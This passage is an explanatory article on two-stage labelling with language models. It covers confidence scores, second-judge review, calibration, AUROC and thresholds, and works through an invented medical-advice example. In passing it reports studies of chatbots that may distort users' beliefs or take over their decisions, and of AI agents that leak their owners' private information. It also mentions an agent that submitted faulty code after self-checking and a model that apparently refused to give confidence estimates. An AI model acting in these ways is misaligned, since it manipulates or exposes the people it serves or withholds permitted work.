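# Two-stage labelling with language models: confidence scores, review by a second judge, and remaining errors

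## How two-stage labelling works

Two-stage labelling uses language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to sort large collections of text. A first model answers the same yes/no question about every text and gives a number for its confidence in each answer. When that number is low, a second judge, usually a larger and more expensive model, answers the question again, and its answer replaces the first. This saves money because most texts are easy and don't need the more expensive model.

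A Boolean label answers one fixed question about one item with true or false, such as whether a message asks for medical advice. A rating of advice from one to ten is not a Boolean label because it has more than two possible values.

People use models for labelling mainly because there is too much text to label by hand. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a model to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, all from about a week in December 2025, for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs or take over a user's decisions. The ratings ran from "none" to "severe". No team of people could have read that many conversations, and because they were private, it was better that nobody did. AI developers also use model labels to grade other models. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), an automated grader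 checked a model's medical answers against lists of yes/no criteria, and 94.5% of its 1,296 judgments matched the majority view of three physicians. Model labels can also serve as training data. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) had a large model answer 24 true/false questions about each of 10,000 Polish texts, then trained much smaller models on the answers.

Using a large language model (LLM) to assess text in place of a human is called "LLM-as-a-judge". Much of the research concerns a different task from labelling single texts, which is choosing the better of two answers. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, accepted a fast judge's confident verdicts and passed the rest to a slower reasoning model. On 1,610 pairs of answers, this was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than OpenAI's GPT-6, at 41% of the fee. The result is encouraging for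 the two-stage design, but it may not carry over to yes/no questions about a single text, because the judge has no second answer for comparison.

### The steps

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 messages that people sent to a chatbot and wants to know which ask for medical advice. This example, including its records and figures, is invented. The researcher starts with a written definition, since two readers could easily disagree about what counts as asking for medical advice.

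```
question:  Does the writer ask for medical advice about a real person?
true:      The writer wants to know what to do about a symptom,
           an illness or a medicine.
false:     The writer only wants a fact explained, or the patient
           is a character in a story.
```

The closest real counterpart comes from the education charity Khan Academy. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) tested this kind of pipeline on 2,100 decisions about whether a high-school student had shown, in conversation with a chatbot, that they understood a mathematical idea. Each definition came with notes for the evaluator and examples of good and bad student work. The instructions also included a tie-break rule that the model should mark a criterion as satisfied only if it was confident. Such rules are common. They reduce the number of wrong "yes" labels but increase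 the number of missed ones, and they mean that a "no" label can stand for either "no" or "not sure".

Next, the first model receives the definition and one text, and returns a record in a fixed format that a program can read.

```
text 4117:   "Gran's tablets say take with food. Does a biscuit count?"
reason:      "Asks about food, not about an illness."
verdict:     false
confidence:  0.62
```

The order of the fields matters because a language model writes from left to right, so each part of the record can draw only on the parts before it. Burleigh put the reason first, then the verdict, then the confidence score, obtained in this case by asking the model, "What is the probability that your scoring judgment is correct?" *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used a different order for a similar record. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 44,588 social network posts by AI agents for whether each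 gave away private information about the agent's owner. The one-sentence reason came last, so it justified a verdict the model had already given.

Researchers need a rule for output that does not fit the format. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical models, counts any record without a valid true or false as "not met". In a two-stage design, it would be more natural to send such an item to the second judge, since an invalid record should not be treated as a confident label.

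The third step compares each confidence score with a threshold, which takes a line of ordinary code and no model. If the threshold is 0.80, for example, only texts with scores below 0.80 go to the second judge.

```
text 4117:  confidence 0.62  below 0.80   send
text 4118:  confidence 0.97  above 0.80   keep
```

The second judge, or adjudicator, then labels the sent item.

```
text 4117:  reason:   "Asks how to take a medicine that a real
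                       person is on."
            verdict:  true
```

Designers can choose how much of the first model's answer to show the second judge. Burleigh's second judges, larger models from the same company as the first, received none of it. After the second call, a program merges the two sets of labels. Storing the first verdict as well is useful because without it nobody can tell later whether the second judge corrected labels or introduced errors.

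```
text 4117:  label true    from second judge  (first verdict: false)
text 4118:  label false   from first model
```

Finally, a person labels a sample of the texts by hand. Comparing these reference labels with the finished labels shows how often the finished labels are right, or at least how often they match that person's.

```
text 4117:  label true    reference label true   match
text 9020:  label false   reference label true   missed yes
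```

Human checks vary a good deal in strictness. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), one of the researchers labelled 194 conversations without seeing the model's labels. Langner and colleagues mostly let their two annotators correct labels they could already see. They had found that when the annotators worked without seeing the labels, agreement dropped only slightly and the work took about 50% longer.

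The choice of sample matters too, because a check confined to low-confidence items can't find errors among the labels that the first model was sure of. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), which extracted facts from clinical trial documents, human reviewers checked the 40 items with the lowest confidence and 24 items picked at random. They upheld the model on 35 of the low-confidence items and all 24 of the random ones. But 24 is a very small sample, and a set of labels with one error in every ten would still pass that check about 8% of the time.

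### Counting the errors

In the invented example, 1,000 of the 10,000 messages ask for medical advice. The first model finds 800 of them and misses 200. It also wrongly flags 450 of the 9,000 messages that do not ask for medical advice. A confusion table shows these counts.

| | First model: yes | First model: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True yes | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| True no | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
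| Total | 1,250 | 8,750 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right, here 9,350 of 10,000, or 93.5%. Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of true yes texts that the model labels yes, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. Specificity is the share of true no texts that the model labels no, here 8,550 of 9,000, or 95%. Precision is the share of the model's yes labels that are right, here 800 of 1,250, or 64%.

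A model with 95% specificity gets more than a third of its yes labels wrong here because the base rate, the share of all texts that are true yes, is only 10%. There are nine times as many true no texts as true yes texts, so wrongly flagging just 5% of the true no texts produces many errors. *How People Use ChatGPT* reports the same problem for one of three categories, conversations in which the user was mainly expressing something. The classifier found 78% of these, but only 35% of the conversations it put in the category belonged there.

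Papers do not always use these words in the same way. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* reports a "false positive rate" of 12% for its confident yes labels, meaning that 45 of the 376 that people checked were wrong. This is one minus precision, whereas most statistics textbooks define the false positive rate as one minus specificity. For the invented model, one minus precision is 36% and one minus specificity is 5%.

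Accuracy has a weakness of its own. A program that answers "no" to every message, without reading any of them, is right 90% of the time. It is only 3.5 points behind the first model and it is useless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each labeller answers yes. The first model answers yes for 12.5% of messages, and the reference label is yes for 10%. If the two were independent, both would be yes for 1.25% of messages (0.125 × 0.10) and both no for 78.75% (0.875 × 0.90), so chance agreement is 80%. Observed agreement is 93.5%, which gives a kappa of (0.935 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or 0.675. For the program that always answers "no", observed and chance agreement are both 90%, so kappa is 0.

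GPT-5.4-nano, one of Burleigh's first models, had an accuracy of 88.2%, more than five points below the invented model's, but its kappa of 0.677 was almost exactly the same. About a quarter of the true labels in that data were yes, so the model's accuracy was well above the roughly 75% it would have scored by answering "no" every time.

A more dramatic case comes from Brazilian court records. Carvalho Neto (2026), in *LegalBench-BR*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to sort appeal cases into five areas of law. Accuracy was 94.5% on a test set in which 78% of the cases were civil, and 65.7% on a set with equal numbers from each area. These are five-way labels, but the mechanism is the one at work in yes/no labels: a model that leans towards the commonest answer looks good wherever that answer is common. (The test labels had themselves started out as Haiku's own, with corrections by fixed rules, so neither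 number measures agreement with lawyers.)

Kappa has limits too, because it also changes with the base rate. If the invented model labelled a new collection in which only 1% of messages are true yes, with the same sensitivity and specificity, its accuracy would rise slightly, to just under 95%, but its precision would fall to 14% and its kappa to 0.22. Real base rates can be far lower. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting a user's beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,100 in 1.5 million. A yes/no labeller with 95% specificity would have produced about 75,000 false alarms on the same conversations.

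### Related designs

Several other arrangements also use more than one judgment per item, and their results often turn up in arguments about two-stage labelling.

The simplest method is a vote. Langner and colleagues ran the same model three times on every text and took the majority answer. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025), three different models voted, and one of them decided the label if all three differed. Voting needs no confidence score, but it triples the number of calls, even on easy items. It also helps only where the voters make different mistakes. Langner and colleagues measured agreement on yes labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and found 0.925 between runs of the model but only about 0.81 between the model and their human annotators. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) rejects a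 panel of models because a second or third model often gave the same label as the first. Its system instead accepts confident labels and sends the rest to human annotators.

In other pipelines, disagreement among the first judges triggers the review. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied 249 cases in which an AI agent had submitted faulty engineering code after checking its own work. The code was for the finite element method, a standard way of simulating physical structures. To find out how the checking had failed, they had three models from different companies read each case and independently decide whether each of six kinds of failure applied. All three gave identical sets of labels in 104 cases, and those labels stood. The other 145 went to a fourth model, which saw the original material and the three verdicts with their reasons, but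 not the judges' names. It was told not to decide by majority vote, and it could add a label that none of the three had given.

This closely resembles two-stage labelling, and the last step is nearly the same, but it selects cases for that step differently. The initial judges flagged their own uncertainty, but the method didn't use those flags to select cases. Every case needed three calls to determine whether it needed a fourth, and 58% did, partly because disagreement over a single label sent the whole case to adjudication. Cases on which the judges agreed skipped adjudication, even if the labels were wrong. Hamdi and colleagues acknowledge that misclassified cases may remain after adjudication.

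Discarding the doubtful items takes less work than reviewing them. To build the Brazilian dataset, Carvalho Neto had Claude 3.5 Haiku give each case a label, a confidence score and a one-sentence justification, then dropped every record with a score below 0.7. That removed 573 of 3,678 cases, or 15.6%. Fixed rules, such as "a case before a criminal chamber is a criminal case", then overturned 196 of the remaining labels, so 6.3% of the labels with a confidence score of 0.7 or more were wrong by the rules' standard.

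Discarding hard items is defensible when collecting training examples, since losing some is acceptable. It is much riskier when counting, because hard items are rarely a random sample of all items. For example, *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* left 3,381 medium-confidence yes labels out of its main analysis to keep the estimate conservative. People checked a sample of 224 of these and judged 132 to be genuine disclosures, which suggests that the analysis excluded about 2,000 real cases. A second judge might have recovered them.

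Some pipelines use more than two stages. *Scaling Dense Retrieval with LLM-Annotated Training Data* (2026) describes three models of increasing size that grade, on a five-level scale, how well a product matches a shopper's search. Each passes the items it is uncertain about to the next larger model. Other pipelines select items for review based on the first model's answer, not its confidence. In *AI for Monitoring and Classifying Data Used in Research Literature*, Macalaba and Solatorio (2026) had a judge re-examine only what an earlier model had flagged.

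### Where errors survive

A short formula in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) gives the accuracy of the merged labels:

merged accuracy = first model's accuracy + (share of items sent × second judge's advantage on them)

The second judge's advantage is its accuracy on the items sent to it minus the first model's accuracy on those same items. Multiplying this advantage by the share of items sent gives the improvement in accuracy over the whole set. If a tenth of the items are sent and the second judge is 20 points more accurate on them, overall accuracy rises by two points. The formula holds for any type of label, including yes/no labels. Any remaining error is either in an item that was never sent or in one that the second judge labelled wrongly.

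One place errors remain is among the kept items. Nobody reviews these again, so the first model's confident mistakes end up in the finished labels, however good the second judge is. Of the invented model's 650 errors, all those with confidence scores at or above the threshold remain. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, every "no" label had high confidence, as might be expected when the prompt told the model to answer "no" if in doubt. People then checked 361 of those labels and found six missed disclosures. Six is a small number to extrapolate from, but it suggests several hundred misses across about 34,000 "no" labels, and a confidence threshold would not have sent any of them for review.

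Errors also remain in the second judge's own rulings. The items sent to it are supposed to be the hard ones, and they are often hard for the second judge too. When Burleigh paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the larger Claude Opus 4.6, 139 of the 2,100 decisions went to Opus. On those 139, Haiku's kappa was 0.211 and Opus's was 0.471, which is much higher but still well below Haiku's 0.831 on the decisions it kept. A second judge can also overturn a correct label, so the merged labels are more accurate than the first model's only if the second judge corrects more labels than it makes wrong.

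## What the first model's confidence score tells you

Two-stage labelling works only if the first model's wrong labels tend to have lower confidence scores than its right ones. Otherwise the second judge mostly re-examines labels that were already right. The strength of this tendency varies a good deal between models and questions, and also depends on how the score is obtained.

### Three ways to get a score

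The simplest way is to ask the model for a number, as Burleigh did. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, asked for a whole number from 1 to 10 and converted it to a score between 0 and 1:

stated confidence = (number − 1) / 9

A score of 10 becomes 1.00, a 9 becomes 0.89 and an 8 becomes 0.78, so a threshold of 0.80 sends every 8 to the second judge and keeps every 9. The bottom half of the scale has no sensible use for a yes/no question, because if a label is more likely wrong than right, the model should give the opposite label.

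The second way is to read the probability of the verdict itself. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking one. At the point where it writes "yes" or "no", a program can record those probabilities:

token confidence = total probability of all spellings of the verdict the model gave

One way to score a "no" verdict is to add up the probabilities the model gave to "no", "No", "NO" and other forms of the word. This takes one call and no extra question, but companies often withhold the probabilities. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, got no usable probabilities from any of the 19 language models they tested. The method also works poorly when the record puts the reason before the verdict. The written reason has usually settled the answer by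 then, so the verdict's probability will tend to be close to 1 even on a hard item.

The third way is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's output, and count the votes:

vote share = votes for the more common verdict / number of votes

Five votes on a yes/no question can only produce scores of 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0. In a variant called Simulated Annotators, the model imitates several different human annotators before the votes are counted.

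The three scores can differ for the same label. In the invented example, the first model wrongly labelled text 4117 (the question about Gran's tablets) "false", with a stated confidence of 0.62. Suppose the token probability was 0.91 and four runs out of five gave "false", for a vote share of 0.80. If texts scoring below 0.80 go to the second judge, the mistake is reviewed when the stated confidence is used, but not when either of the other scores is used. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. A threshold that suits one kind of score therefore may not suit another.

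### Calibration and error ranking

A score is calibrated if it matches the share of labels that are right: of all the labels with a score of 0.8, 80% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It groups the labels into bins by score, finds the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of labels in the bin × |accuracy − average confidence|)

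The Brier score works on single labels. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

AUROC measures how well the confidence scores rank right labels above wrong ones. It is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong label in which the right label has the higher score, with ties counting as half. It depends only on the order of the scores, not their size.

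The following invented scores show how far the two can come apart. Two models each label ten texts, and each gets seven right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the seven right labels | 0.70 each | 0.99 each |
| Score on the three wrong labels | 0.70 each | 0.95 each |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.278 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Sent with a threshold of 0.80 | all ten | none |
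| Sent with a threshold of 0.97 | all ten | the three wrong ones |

Model A's confidence scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which labels to review. Model B's scores are badly overconfident, but the right threshold separates all its errors from its correct labels. Model A still has the better Brier score, which combines calibration with the ability to separate errors from correct labels.

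If the first model gave its label for each of the 10,000 messages a score of 0.935, its calibration error would be zero, because 93.5% of the labels are right. But no threshold on that score could separate the 650 errors from the correct labels.

Bad calibration is also much easier to repair than poor error ranking. A researcher with some hand-labelled texts can discover that model B's labels are often wrong at a score of 0.95, and move the threshold or rescale the scores. Rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, so it can't help model A. Error ranking therefore matters more for choosing which items to send to the second judge. Calibration matters when someone uses the scores as error rates, for instance to estimate how many mistakes remain among the kept items.

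### Confidence in yes/no grading

In the study by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, a model reads a student's answer and decides whether it satisfies one item of a marking scheme. Every label is therefore Boolean, which makes the task close to the first stage of two-stage labelling. The three datasets contain long answers in chemistry, short answers in general science, and short answers about electronics, almost 23,000 in all. The researchers compared the three kinds of confidence on seven models that anyone can download, with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters (a rough measure of size).

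The stated number had the lowest calibration error on all three datasets, for both the smaller and the larger models. In the table below, the calibration errors and Brier scores are the study's overall averages, and the AUROC values are averages over the three datasets.

| Source of confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC, smaller models | AUROC, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
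| Stated number | 0.166 | 0.223 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Vote share, five runs | 0.229 | 0.241 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Token probability | 0.235 | 0.244 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The researchers recommend stated confidence based on the calibration results, but the last two columns are less encouraging. An AUROC of 0.63 means that a correct label gets a higher score than an incorrect one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the larger models, token probability, which has the worst calibration, ranks errors about as well as stated confidence. The highest AUROC in the study, 0.728, came from a token probability.

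Vote share did badly despite using five times as many model calls. All five votes agreed on 89.5% of labels, so the average vote share was about 0.97, but the majority verdict was right only about 74% of the time. That gap accounts for practically all of the calibration error. Asking the same model again mostly repeats its mistakes. Split votes made up less than 11% of labels and wrong verdicts about 26%, so even if every split vote had gone the wrong way, more than half of the errors were unanimous.

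Scores from the other two methods also bunched near the top. Of the pooled scores, 86% were above 0.8 and fewer than 1% were below 0.2, so a threshold of 0.5 would send almost nothing to the second judge. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues advise setting the threshold after looking at the scores a model produces. This seems right, since most of the information in the scores may be in the difference between 0.85 and 0.95.

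They also measured how many labels a user could keep while holding the error rate among them to 5%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had the best-calibrated stated confidence of the seven, with an average error of 0.100 and an AUROC of 0.668. On the general science answers, a user could keep only 11.5% of its labels. The best run by any model allowed 19.5%. A two-stage design with the same target would therefore have to send more than 80% of items to the second judge, which would eliminate most of the savings. These models were fairly weak graders, with average accuracy between about 69% and 78%, but the invented first model has an error rate of 6.5% before any review, so it is much closer to a 5% target.

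Other studies reach different conclusions about which kind of score is best. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, whose stated confidence was at the top of the scale 97.7% of the time. For that model, a measure of how widely its token probabilities were spread was clearly better than stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.701 against 0.554.

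*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared confidence signals from GPT-4.1-mini on 50 very hard multiple-choice science questions, including a fourth method that asks the model whether its own answer is true and reads the probability of the word "True". Vote share correlated most strongly with being right (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the fourth method), but stated confidence was best at picking out a reliable subset of answers. With only 50 questions, these differences could all be due to chance, and the questions were not yes/no.

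Asking a large model to state its confidence as a number is still a sensible first choice, because it takes almost no extra computation. With a small model, relying on the stated number without also trying the token probabilities is risky.

### Confidence on social-science labels

Ibrahim and Zaki tested newer models on a wider range of questions. They took 18 published classification tasks, with 7,977 texts in total, and asked 19 language models for a label and a confidence from 0 to 100. Only six of the tasks have two possible answers, and one has 114, so the results apply only loosely to Boolean labels.

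They also tested Jev, which the company TypeSafe released in September 2026 and which was the fast judge in the study by Li and colleagues. Jev is a decision model that picks from a list of answers and gives a probability for each, without writing any text. Labelling the whole collection with Jev cost $0.21, compared with $0.34 to $62.99 for the language models.

The table gives medians over 15 tasks for some of the models. (The other three tasks served as a pilot.)

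| Model | Calibration error | Items with confidence of 0.9 or more | Accuracy on those items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.075 | 10% | 94% |
| Jev | 0.157 | 38% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 74% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86% | 64% |

Ibrahim and Zaki predicted that Jev would be better calibrated than all 19 language models. It was better calibrated than 16 of them, but three Claude models ranked above it. The exact order depends on the choice of bins. When each bin holds the same number of items, Sonnet 5 falls slightly behind Jev, though Opus 5 stays ahead.

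The other columns matter more for a two-stage design. A threshold of 0.9 would keep 86% of GPT-5.6 Luna's labels on the median task, but more than a third of those would be wrong. With Sonnet 5, nearly all the kept labels would be correct, but about 90% of the items would go to the second judge. A well-calibrated model is rarely confident on hard questions.

The study reports the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of items kept, instead of AUROC. This area rises with accuracy as well as with good ranking. The study also includes a real case resembling model A, a very small open decision model with a calibration error of 0.128, lower than Jev's. Ibrahim and Zaki concluded that this model's confidence had almost no ranking value.

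The worst failure was on classifying empathy in online peer-support conversations, a task with three possible answers. Jev gave 78% of the items a confidence of at least 0.9. Only 38.3% of those labels were right, barely above its 37.1% accuracy on the whole task and close to the 33% expected from guessing. Its calibration error was 0.538.

The three Claude models that did well overall were as inaccurate as Jev on this task, with calibration errors between 0.51 and 0.53. The reference labels don't seem to be random, because an older and much smaller model trained on examples of them had scored 71.6 on macro-F1 (precision and recall combined for each possible answer, then averaged), while the best of the 19 language models scored 31.4. The most likely explanation is that the labels follow a convention that models can learn from examples but that the written instructions don't convey. If so,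 a model that reads "empathy" in its everyday sense will be confidently wrong, and a second judge with the same instructions may well repeat the error.

Good calibration on one question is weak evidence of good calibration on the next. Jev had the best calibration of any model on features of Indian English dialect, at 0.063, though Ibrahim and Zaki had expected it to be unusually bad on that task. They recommend checking confidence against a small hand-labelled set for each new question.

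They then used Jev as the first stage of a pipeline. Its labels with confidence of 0.9 or more had a median accuracy of 81.5%, below the 85% target they had set in advance. Accuracy on these labels was 97.5% for figurative language, but only 61.1% for predicting whether a conversation will turn toxic and 38.3% for empathy. The toxicity task has only two possible answers, so guessing would get about half right.

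Sending the less confident items to a language model worked better:

| Partner model | Threshold | Partner alone | Jev plus partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.8 | 67.8% | 67.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.5 | 62.6% | 63.8% |

The Gemini pipeline cost 56% as much as Gemini alone. A third pipeline, with Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 63.9%, compared with 62.2% for Haiku alone, at 27% of the cost. A pipeline can beat the language model alone because Jev and the language models get different items wrong, so a mediocre confidence score may still be worth using. But the thresholds differ between language models, and a researcher starting on a new question would have to choose a threshold before seeing results like these.

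Asking for confidence can also change accuracy. The median change in the pilot tasks was only 0.2 percentage points, but the largest was 11.4. DeepSeek V3.2 returned a negative number for 55% of items, apparently as a refusal to estimate, so a pipeline needs a rule for handling negative scores.

Some designers might prefer to tell the model how costly mistakes are and let it decide which items need review. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested something similar with exam questions, not labels. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and declining to answer scored zero. Answering then pays only when confidence is at least

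λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 4, for example, the break-even confidence is 0.80. The researchers raised the penalty as high as 100, but the models still answered nearly every question and their stated confidence hardly changed. Applying the formula outside the models, using their own confidence scores, gave better results. On a set of extremely hard questions, GPT-5-mini's average score under high penalties (divided by the penalty to make results comparable) rose from −0.54 to −0.09. This supports comparing confidence scores with a threshold in ordinary code, but it also shows the limits of that method, since declining every question would have scored zero.

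### When people check the doubtful labels

In two studies, people reviewed the labels a model was least confident in, with nearly opposite results. Reviewers in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, the clinical-trial study, upheld 35 of 40 labels, while those in *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) removed 31 of 38.

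Wu and colleagues studied how developers change other people's "skills", which are packages of instructions for AI agents. Claude Opus 4.8 read each set of changes and decided which of 46 patterns it showed, such as adding a step or translating the text, in effect giving a yes/no label for each pattern. The model also rated its confidence in each label it assigned as high, medium or low.

The biggest difference is probably what "low" meant. Wu and colleagues instructed the model to give low confidence when the evidence for a label was indirect or incomplete, or came only from the developer's own summary of the change. Their reviewers then removed labels that the changes themselves did not support. The model flagged labels by almost the same test that the reviewers used to reject them, so their agreement is not surprising.

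In the clinical study, the "low" scores were simply the 40 lowest, whatever their values, and the bottom 40 of a very reliable set can still be mostly right. The scores also came from a late stage of the process. GPT-5 had the full trial document and three candidate answers, one from a person and two from other models, and could choose one or write its own. Many of the errors that a first model would make had probably been removed by then. Finally, the items were extracted facts, often in free text, and reviewers can accept more than one wording of such facts, unlike a yes/no label.

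The clinical result is weak evidence either way. Reviewers rejected five of the 40 low-confidence items and none of the 24 randomly chosen ones, but if the five rejections had fallen at random among all 64 items, all five would have landed in the low-confidence group about 9% of the time.

The skills study gives much better evidence that low confidence can mark errors, since reviewers removed about 82% of low-confidence labels and only about 4% of labels in a random sample. The low-confidence flag still missed most of the problems. Reviewers removed 30 labels in the random sample, and at most 13 of those could have been low-confidence, because at least 25 of the 38 low-confidence labels were outside the sample. Reviewers also added 136 labels that the model had left out, which had no confidence scores because the model scored only the patterns it assigned. A Boolean pipeline avoids this gap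 if the model gives a score with every "no" as well as every "yes".

In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) checked the whole range of confidence scores. They asked GPT-5 which of two stories was closer to a third, with a confidence from 1 to 5, and compared its choices with those of two human annotators on 100 sets of stories. GPT-5 gave 69 sets the top score, and on those it agreed with the annotators 92.8% of the time. On the other 31, agreement works out at about 55%, slightly above the 50% expected by chance with two possible answers. A two-stage design needs this gap between confident and doubtful answers, although GPT-5 was comparing stories here rather than labelling them. The 31 doubtful sets may have been harder, as Thennal D K and Hatzel suggest when they warn that a cutoff favours easy items.

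### Ambiguous texts and misread texts

A low score can mean that the model has trouble reading the text, or that the definition doesn't settle which label is right. Text 4117 is an example of the first. The definition covers questions about what to do about a medicine, but the first model misread the question about Gran's tablets as one about food. Text 5220, another invented message, reads "Is it normal for knees to click?" The writer may have a clicking knee and want to know what to do about it, or may just want a fact explained. A second judge that reads better can correct the label on text 4117, but it can only offer another opinion on text 5220 because the definition doesn't settle that case.

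*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) examines how ambiguity affects the link between a model's uncertainty and its errors in question answering. One ambiguous question asks for the word for mixing up the letters of a word, and both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are reasonable answers. Models made many more errors on unambiguous questions when their uncertainty was high, but their error rate on ambiguous questions was about the same whether uncertainty was high or low. Adding information about which questions were ambiguous improved predictions of the models' errors.

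The scores themselves are little help in telling the two apart. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tried to detect ambiguous questions from the usual uncertainty measures, and for one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC on the main dataset was only about 0.54. Signals from inside the model reached 0.73, but most commercial services don't give users access to them.

Ambiguity also seems to be common among the items that models get "wrong". *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with human annotators across 14 studies and found that models disagreed with people mainly on texts that also divided people. Models also disagreed with one another more on those texts. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) studied human labelling and found that ambiguous items were roughly nine times as likely to have a wrong label. That figure may overstate the effect, because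 the researchers identified ambiguous items partly from the pattern of the labels.

Sometimes the error is in the reference label. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?*, van Weesep, Tedoldi and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify laboratory tests of how substances affect living systems. Many apparent model errors turned out to be inconsistencies between databases. Of 236 tests with labels from two curated sources, 24 had conflicting labels. An experienced curator changed some of their own labels after seeing the evidence a model gave for its answers.

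The most direct way to find out which kind of doubt is present is to have two people label the same items separately. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) did this with two graduate students, who labelled 40 texts for each of four tasks using the same instructions as the models. In the invented example, a researcher could have two people label a sample of the messages due to go to the second judge. If the two people agree with each other but not with the first model, the model has probably misread the text. If they disagree with each other about messages like text 5220, the researcher can add a line to the definition saying whether "is this normal?" counts as asking for advice, then run the first model again.

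## Which labels are sent for review

In the invented example, the researcher sets the threshold at 0.80. Of the 10,000 messages, 2,000 have a confidence score below it and go to the second judge. The other 8,000 keep their first label.

| | Sent | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| False yes labels | 320 | 130 | 450 |
| False no labels | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| All errors | 400 | 250 | 650 |
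| Error rate | 20% | 3.1% | 6.5% |

The confidence scores are clearly useful, since 2,000 messages picked at random would contain only about 130 errors. But the other 250 errors are among the kept messages, so even a perfect second judge couldn't raise accuracy above 97.5%. It would also leave 120 of the 1,000 true yes messages labelled no.

A higher threshold leaves fewer errors among the kept items but requires more reviews, and the gain from each extra review usually shrinks because the most doubtful items go first. To raise the ceiling from 97.5% to 99%, the researcher would have to send another 150 of the errors for review. Since only 3.1% of the kept labels are wrong, this would take about 4,800 extra reviews if the researcher picked messages at random, and fewer with a good confidence score.

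### Weighing errors against reviews

C. K. Chow published the classic rule for this choice in 1970. Suppose that the reviewer is always right. Sending an item then costs one review, and keeping it costs, on average, its chance of being wrong times the cost of an error. The item should therefore go to review when

chance of error > cost of a review / cost of an error

If an error is ten times as bad as having to do a review, a label should be reviewed when its chance of being wrong is above 10%. If the confidence scores are calibrated, those are the labels that score below 0.90. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes the general version, in which every refusal to answer carries a fixed penalty.

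If one error counts as much as ten reviews, the 650 errors in the invented example are equivalent to 6,500 reviews when no labels are checked. With a threshold of 0.80 and a perfect reviewer, the total falls to 4,500, because there are 2,000 reviews and 250 remaining errors. If an error counts only as much as five reviews, the total is 3,250 with or without the second stage.

That tie means the scores below 0.80 must be slightly too low. When one error counts as much as five reviews, Chow's rule puts the threshold at exactly 0.80. If the scores were calibrated, every item below that threshold would have more than a 20% chance of being wrong, but the items sent for review are wrong only 20% of the time on average. Some of them are probably safe enough that reviewing them isn't worthwhile.

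Chow's rule is optimal only if the researcher knows the exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. But the scores need to be accurate only near the cutoff. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when the cutoff is 0.80, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A researcher can check this accuracy by hand-labelling some messages that scored just below the cutoff. If one error is as bad as ten reviews, and fewer than one in ten of the model's labels for these messages is wrong, the cutoff is too high.

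Sending an item for review is less useful when the reviewer makes mistakes. If researchers can't quantify how much an error matters, they can instead fix the number of reviews and send that many items, starting with those whose labels have the lowest confidence scores.

### Different thresholds for yes and no

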